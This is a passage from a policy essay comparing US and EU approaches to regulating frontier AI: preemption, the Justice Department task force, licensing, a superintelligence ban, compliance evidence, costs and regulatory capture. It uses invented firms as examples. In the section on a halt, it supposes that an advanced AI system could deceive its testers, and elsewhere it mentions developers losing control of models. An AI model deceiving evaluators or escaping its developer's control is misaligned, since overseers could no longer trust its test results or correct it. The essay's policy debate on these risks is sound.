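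The political objection to a floor is harder to answer. AI companies would have to follow new federal rules on top of stricter state ones, so they would have little reason to support the bill. The November revision, which dropped preemption, has no Republican sponsor, and a bill will probably still need Republican votes in the new Senate. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that the midterms could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

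Congress could also choose something between a floor and a ceiling. Since 1967 federal law has let California apply for permission to set stricter vehicle emission standards, which other states may then copy. Carmakers therefore face at most two sets of standards. A similar rule for frontier AI would allow one stricter alternative to the federal standard instead of 50. Its weakness is that the federal government can withdraw permission, as Congress did in 2025 when it revoked several of California's approvals.

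If the sponsors return to preemption to win Republican votes, a limited version of section 9 seems the most defensible. It would override a state duty only where a federal duty on the same subject already binds the same developer, and it would expire after a few years. Developers would avoid duplicate rules, and the public would keep each state protection until a federal one replaced it.

### The Justice Department's task force

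The Trump administration has also tried to overturn state AI laws in court. In December 2025, the president ordered the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge them, and the department created it in January 2026. The order cannot override a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges that the law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal law.

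Its most prominent case concerned Colorado's 2024 AI act. The AI company xAI sued the state in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case later that month, arguing that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado replaced the act in May, before the court ruled on the merits. The administration got much of what it wanted, but state legislators had been trying to rewrite the act since 2025, so it is hard to tell how much the lawsuit contributed.

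The task force does not appear to have sued over the three frontier laws. One of its likely arguments, that the laws burden interstate commerce too heavily, looks weak. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law against selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states raise nearly all the pigs. A court that followed this ruling would be unlikely to strike down SB 53 merely because it affects developers elsewhere. This is probably one reason the administration still wants Congress to act.

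### The EU's ceiling

The EU largely prevents its member states from setting stricter rules. The AI Act is a regulation, so it applies directly in all 27 member states, and under its opening recital they may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act allows it.

The Act does allow some additions. A country can give workers more protection when employers use AI, and can restrict facial recognition by the police more tightly. Countries also keep control of national security and much of their criminal law. Italy's 2025 AI law, for example, made it a crime to spread harmful deepfakes. But if France adopted the 24-hour law for frontier developers, the European Commission would probably object, because the AI Act already regulates how those developers report incidents.

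By contrast, the EU's main cybersecurity directive, NIS2, sets minimum requirements that member states may exceed. It already requires an early warning within 24 hours of a serious incident. A country can therefore have stricter rules for a hacked power company than for a frontier model whose developer has lost control of it.

Blocking stricter local laws is easier to defend in the EU's AI Act than in the US proposals, because the Act requires developers of the riskiest models to reduce the risks, and the member states' governments helped to negotiate and approve it. But member states still depend on the EU to keep to its schedule. When the EU postponed the rules for AI in lending and recruitment until December 2027, a country that wanted similar rules sooner could not easily pass its own.

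## How tightly should a framework bind AI companies?

US politicians' positions range from letting frontier developers regulate themselves to imprisoning people for building superintelligence. The table lists the main ones from loosest to tightest.

| Position | What a developer must do | Who supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary standards | Keep whatever promises it chooses to make | President Trump, House Speaker Mike Johnson |
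| Mandatory disclosure | Publish its safety rules, follow them and report incidents | The legislatures of California and New York |
| Verified adequacy | Let outsiders judge its safeguards, but normally make the final decision itself | The FRONTIER Act's sponsors, OpenAI |
| Approval before release | Get a licence or go through a government test | Senators Schiff, Hawley and Blumenthal |
| A halt | Stop building some systems altogether | Senator Bernie Sanders, Representative Greg Casar |

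### Voluntary standards and competition with China

Johnson's main argument against binding rules is that a moratorium on AI development would make the US "lose our edge to China", as Roll Call reported in September. American law does not bind Chinese laboratories, so an official who delays an American model for a month gives Chinese developers a month to catch up. If the most capable AI brings military and economic power, losing the lead could be worse than a somewhat higher risk of accidents. Trump adds that the government already has "tremendous" criminal and regulatory power over AI companies.

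This is a good argument against rules that slow development a lot, but most of the proposed rules would not do that. Publishing a safety framework takes little time, and better security for model weights would make it harder for China to steal them. Even a 30-day review of every model would delay each release by a month without the delays adding up, if developers kept working during the reviews.

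China also has binding rules. Developers must register many public chatbots and pass a security assessment before launch, although officials largely check for political content.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shares the worry about China but still supports regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants export controls to protect the American lead while Congress regulates the developers.

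Johnson also said that companies should slow down if they want to. But each company may want to slow down only if its rivals do. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January that he would support a pause if he knew other companies and countries would join it, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A national law can give companies that assurance about their domestic rivals, but assurance about foreign ones requires an agreement with other countries.

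Senator Thom Tillis, a retiring North Carolina Republican, suggested a compromise in which the industry would write its own rules and Congress would then turn some of them into law.

### Mandatory disclosure

Supporters of disclosure laws can reasonably argue that nobody yet knows how to define a safe frontier model. A law that requires developers to publish their methods lets outsiders compare those methods, and Congress can set standards later with better evidence. Such a law is also easy to write. In its commentary on OpenAI's proposals, the Institute for Security and Technology calls transparency the most "build-ready" requirement because companies, California and the EU have already produced templates.

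The weakness is that the developer writes both the safety framework and the report, and decides what to redact. The institute points out that an audit of whether a company follows its framework would not reveal whether its report left something out. It recommends a fixed list of contents for the report, a full copy for the regulator and someone to settle disputes over redactions.

OpenAI opposed California's disclosure law but asked the state to strengthen it after the Hugging Face break-in, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). By July, in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), the company was praising the state laws as the start of a national standard.

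### OpenAI's blueprint and verified adequacy

OpenAI set out what it wanted from Congress on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order on advanced AI. *A blueprint for a federal framework* (OpenAI, 2026) asks lawmakers to:

- require safety frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports, annual audits, security for unreleased weights and whistleblower protection
- have CAISI evaluate the most capable models before public release
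- have certified private assessors examine developers periodically, including how far AI is speeding up AI research
- stop federal agencies from using frontier models that nobody has evaluated
- preempt state laws on the same risks

OpenAI wanted a civilian body to do the testing, while Trump's order gave the National Security Agency a central role (SiliconANGLE, *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety*, 2026).

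The evaluation would be mandatory, but CAISI could only recommend safeguards. The developer would make the decision and publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

OpenAI's approach avoids giving one office the power to hold up a useful product because of a mistake or political pressure. The Institute for Security and Technology accepts this aim as legitimate and thinks publicity and liability would work well enough for most risks. But it calls the approach the weakest part of the blueprint for catastrophic risks, because a lawsuit cannot undo a pandemic. It suggests a limited extension when CAISI runs late. This seems clearly better than automatic release, since a developer would lose a few weeks at most.

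The institute also found that OpenAI had left some of the hardest questions open. Several provisions depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint doesn't define. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report. There is also no agreed way to measure recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wants CAISI to work out the measures with the developers, who would then have a large say in what counts as dangerous.

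Under the FRONTIER Act, licensed assessors would judge a developer's safeguards, but they could not normally stop a release either. Safety groups consider this too little, and even the sponsors describe the bill as a beginning. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Suhas Subramanyam calling it "not perfect" but an important first step.

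### Approval before release

An aircraft manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the Federal Aviation Administration has certified it. Amodei used this comparison in June to argue for mandatory outside testing and a government power to block dangerous models, according to The Decoder. A licence of this kind puts the burden of proof on the developer, who has to show in advance that a model is safe enough. Under an emergency power, officials have to show quickly that the model is dangerous.

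Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence. Hawley and Blumenthal's older bill would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The two senators pressed congressional leaders for a vote in September, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

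A licensing office would probably be too cautious in some cases. An official who approves a model that causes a disaster will face years of hearings, but few people will notice if the same official delays a model that would have sped up cancer research. Officials could also use licences to reward friendly companies.

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) offers lawmakers options they can combine when deciding how tightly to bind AI companies. One would let the agency act only on listed violations, such as an inadequate evaluation or an evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk. Another would require the agency to ask a court for any penalty or restriction.

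A bigger problem is that approval before release can come too late. The Hugging Face and Medicare incidents both involved agents OpenAI was running internally, so a licence for public release would not have prevented either. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies, and Amodei has called for embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with some embedded evaluators, and Amodei says the White House's September accord with the industry recommended similar steps.

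Amodei's November essay also calls for risk assessments, testing and audits, a legal "speed limit" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and controls on how fast frontier AI advances. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. But supervising models during development makes more sense than relying mainly on a check at release, especially if developers increasingly use their best models to build the next ones.

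### A halt to some development

Sanders and Casar go much further in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, which would permanently ban developing superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency has rules in place. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty". After the pause, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026).

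The argument for a ban is that if nobody knows how to control a system smarter than people, humanity might not recover from the first serious failure, and testing would not help much if the system could deceive its testers. Several employees of leading AI companies support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

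Amodei thinks stopping or pausing AI would be infeasible and undesirable. An American ban would not stop other countries, so its sponsors also want international agreements and export controls. A ban would also give up or delay benefits in medicine and science, although this matters less if the chance of losing control of AI is high.

A more immediate problem is that the sponsors' definition of superintelligence covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. Some current models arguably do this already, in which case the bill would ban products that people use every day. A second definition covers systems able to plan and carry out actions that disempower humanity. This is much closer to the real worry, but a developer might not find out that its model qualifies until after training it.

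A Senate fight over who should lead the new agency could also turn a short pause into a long one. A fixed end date that Congress could extend would avoid this.

In March, Sanders had proposed an indirect pause. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law that protects the public from AI. This would be easier to enforce than a ban on certain research, because large building sites are hard to hide. But it would also block data centres for ordinary uses, and companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have.

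### Present harms, small companies and open models

Labour and consumer groups complain instead that the frontier bills concentrate on the wrong harms. If an AI system wrongly cut off benefits for a million people, that would not count as a catastrophe under the FRONTIER Act. The AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, wants limits on AI surveillance and automated discipline at work. California's unions got a bill on such "robo bosses" through the legislature in 2025, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

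The Institute for Security and Technology notes that OpenAI's definition of safety leaves out privacy, discrimination, fraud and job losses. It calls the narrow focus defensible but convenient for the company, because the omitted harms lead to most AI regulation and to continuing costs for anyone selling a product.

Putting catastrophic risk in a separate law is sensible, because the people who test whether models can help with weapons are unlikely to be good at employment law. But a separate law does little for someone who has already lost a job or a benefit unless Congress also passes the other laws, or at least leaves the states free to do so.

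Small companies mostly worry about cost. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replied that it covers only a "handful" of companies and not start-ups. That is largely true today, but a growing company could cross the threshold. The Institute for Security and Technology describes the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint as a "tollbooth" for start-ups entering the frontier tier, and says the effect depends on where the threshold is and who pays. A public fund could pay for a small company's first evaluation.

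Developers of open-weight models can't see how people use a model they have released, so a duty to monitor incidents after release makes little sense for them. The AI researcher Fei-Fei Li argued in 2024 that a stricter California bill, SB 1047, would discourage open releases by making developers responsible for changes other people make to their models. *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026) says that Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has disagreed with Amodei about open models all year.

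Open models let universities and small firms do work that would otherwise depend on a few large companies. If American developers stopped publishing them, many users would probably switch to Chinese ones. But a model that helps someone make a pathogen is no safer when its developer is small or gives it away. The fairest approach is probably to test open models before release and excuse their developers from duties they can't carry out afterwards. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would require the testing, since it counts an open release as deployment, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

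### Do companies keep their promises?

The case for voluntary standards depends heavily on whether companies keep their promises. The evidence is not encouraging, but much of it concerns how good the promises were rather than whether companies kept them.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, partly drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A company that adopted the best practice of every rival would have scored 54%, three times the median of about 18%. Many commitments were so vague that outsiders could not tell whether a company had kept them.

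By July 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found that these frameworks had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear authority to make decisions. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but its findings are consistent with the earlier study.

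Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, compared the public conduct of 16 companies with promises they had made to the Biden administration. The companies averaged 53% overall but only 17% for securing model weights. Companies may have done security work without publicising it, so the second figure could be too low. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* also describes companies' record on earlier commitments as inconsistent.

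The most specific accusations come from the Midas Project, a watchdog group. In February it claimed that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards OpenAI's own framework required for a model with such strong cyber capabilities, Fortune reported. OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also act autonomously for long periods, and admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous. In September the group said that OpenAI had not published promised risk assessments for its Astra models, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*).

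No court has found these allegations true, but the February dispute still shows why vague promises are a problem even when they are legally binding. Under California's law, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation, as METR explains, but a prosecutor must first establish what the framework means.

For the EU's Code of Practice, the available studies measure how open companies are, which is only part of what the code requires:

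- *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies that signed the code an average score 11.2 points higher than companies that didn't. Its researchers thought the code had had little effect so far, because it came out midway through their work and the EU was not yet enforcing penalties.
- *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, compared 39 models, 18 of them from signatories. The signatories' models scored 27.6 on average and the others 26.3. The signatories did better on information about use and deployment (63.0% against 46.8%) but worse on training and data (45.1% against 51.2%).

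Neither comparison shows that signing caused the difference, because companies that were already more open may have been more willing to sign. Both also came out before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to fine these developers, so the next editions will be a better test.

### What does compliance cost?

There is little evidence on cost, and the best-known figures do not concern frontier models. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation estimated that the EU AI Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years. The estimate relied on a study for the European Commission, which found that compliance could raise spending on an AI system by as much as 17%. The study's researchers objected that this figure applied only to high-risk systems, and only if a company was not already doing any of the required work.

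Delay could easily cost a large frontier developer more than paperwork. Cedar, the largest of the invented companies, has annual revenue of about $67 billion. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10%, a 30-day delay would cost about $550 million, nearly 70 times the annual cost of 20 compliance staff at $400,000 each. The loss would be smaller if the review took place during safety tests Cedar was doing anyway.

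Companies sometimes accept delays of this length without a law requiring them. Amodei announced in November that Anthropic had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. But a company that chooses its own delay can pick a convenient time, and a weaker competitor might not be able to sustain one.

Evidence from privacy law suggests that small companies suffer more when a rule applies to everyone. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studies 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and estimates that the EU's data protection law caused about a third of them to disappear and halved the number of new ones. Most frontier bills should do much less damage because they exempt nearly all small companies. Still, the result is a good reason to keep such exemptions if lawmakers extend the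 rules to all AI companies.

### Would regulation drive AI abroad?

Most of these laws apply to anyone who sells in the country, so a developer could not avoid them by moving abroad. If Cedar moved its headquarters to Toronto but kept its American customers, the FRONTIER Act would still cover it. A company would have to stop selling in the country, and few would do that to avoid an audit.

A ban on development would give companies a much stronger reason to leave, since they could train a forbidden model in another country even if they could not sell it at home. They would need enough chips, electricity and willing staff there, and the US could use export controls to make the chips harder to get.

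There is little direct evidence so far on whether strict rules drive AI companies away. California's law has been in force for almost a year, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still have their headquarters in the state. But the law is fairly light and they would still have to comply if they left, so their staying is weak evidence of how companies would respond to stricter rules. Europe had few frontier developers before the AI Act, so their scarcity now doesn't show that the act drove them away.

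Studies of other regulations give mixed results. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones. It found that the EU's data protection law led the European companies to store 26% less data and do 15% less computing than the American ones, but it does not show that the lost activity moved elsewhere. *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (Dechezleprêtre and Sato, 2017) reviewed research on environmental rules and found some adverse effects on trade, jobs and where factories locate, especially in heavily polluting industries. These effects were small compared with general trends in production.

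Companies are more likely to keep a product out of a market with strict rules than to relocate. In 2024 Meta said it would not release a new Llama model in the EU because regulation there was unpredictable. Europeans can therefore lose access to a useful product even if no developer moves.

### Do developers shape the rules to suit themselves?

Critics also suspect that developers who ask for regulation want rules that favour them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) argues that Amodei should not set the pace of an industry that Anthropic is leading. A leading company can benefit from slowing everyone down, or from duties that it already meets and its smaller rivals do not.

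The Institute for Security and Technology found a subtler risk in OpenAI's request for legal certainty when developers work together on safety. It reads this as a request for protection from antitrust law. Sharing warnings about attacks is fairly harmless, but companies could use the same protection to agree on when to release new models and compete less.

The developers answer, in part, that they have expertise governments lack. OpenAI says a framework should not lock in the current industry structure, and Anthropic proposes fines that rise with global revenue. A company that only wanted to avoid the burden of regulation could instead support Johnson and ask for no rules at all. But once a company expects some regulation, it has a strong interest in helping to write it.

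Anthropic's own proposals are strict in some respects and lenient in others. Its June framework would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold, so it would probably cover more of Anthropic's own models. It would also cover Birch, the invented laboratory with almost no revenue, because Birch spends more than $1 billion a year on AI. But it would give developers 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, and would count a loss of control only if it caused death or injury. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October would allow the suspension of a model only for an imminent threat, while the June framework included options for acting on any significant catastrophic risk.

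The bills that legislatures weakened are better evidence for the charge of capture. California's law lost safety and liability provisions after the industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). CSIS found a similar pattern across the states, where the strictest bills failed and more modest ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. Some of the strict bills may have been badly written, but companies clearly have more influence than most of the people the laws are meant to protect.

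Excluding developers from the process would make the rules worse, because officials need their technical knowledge. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests publishing the test methods, having outsiders validate them and leaving the final wording to a public body. Congress could also require regulators to publish the changes each company requests. A company that wanted a longer reporting deadline or a higher threshold would then have to defend the request in public.
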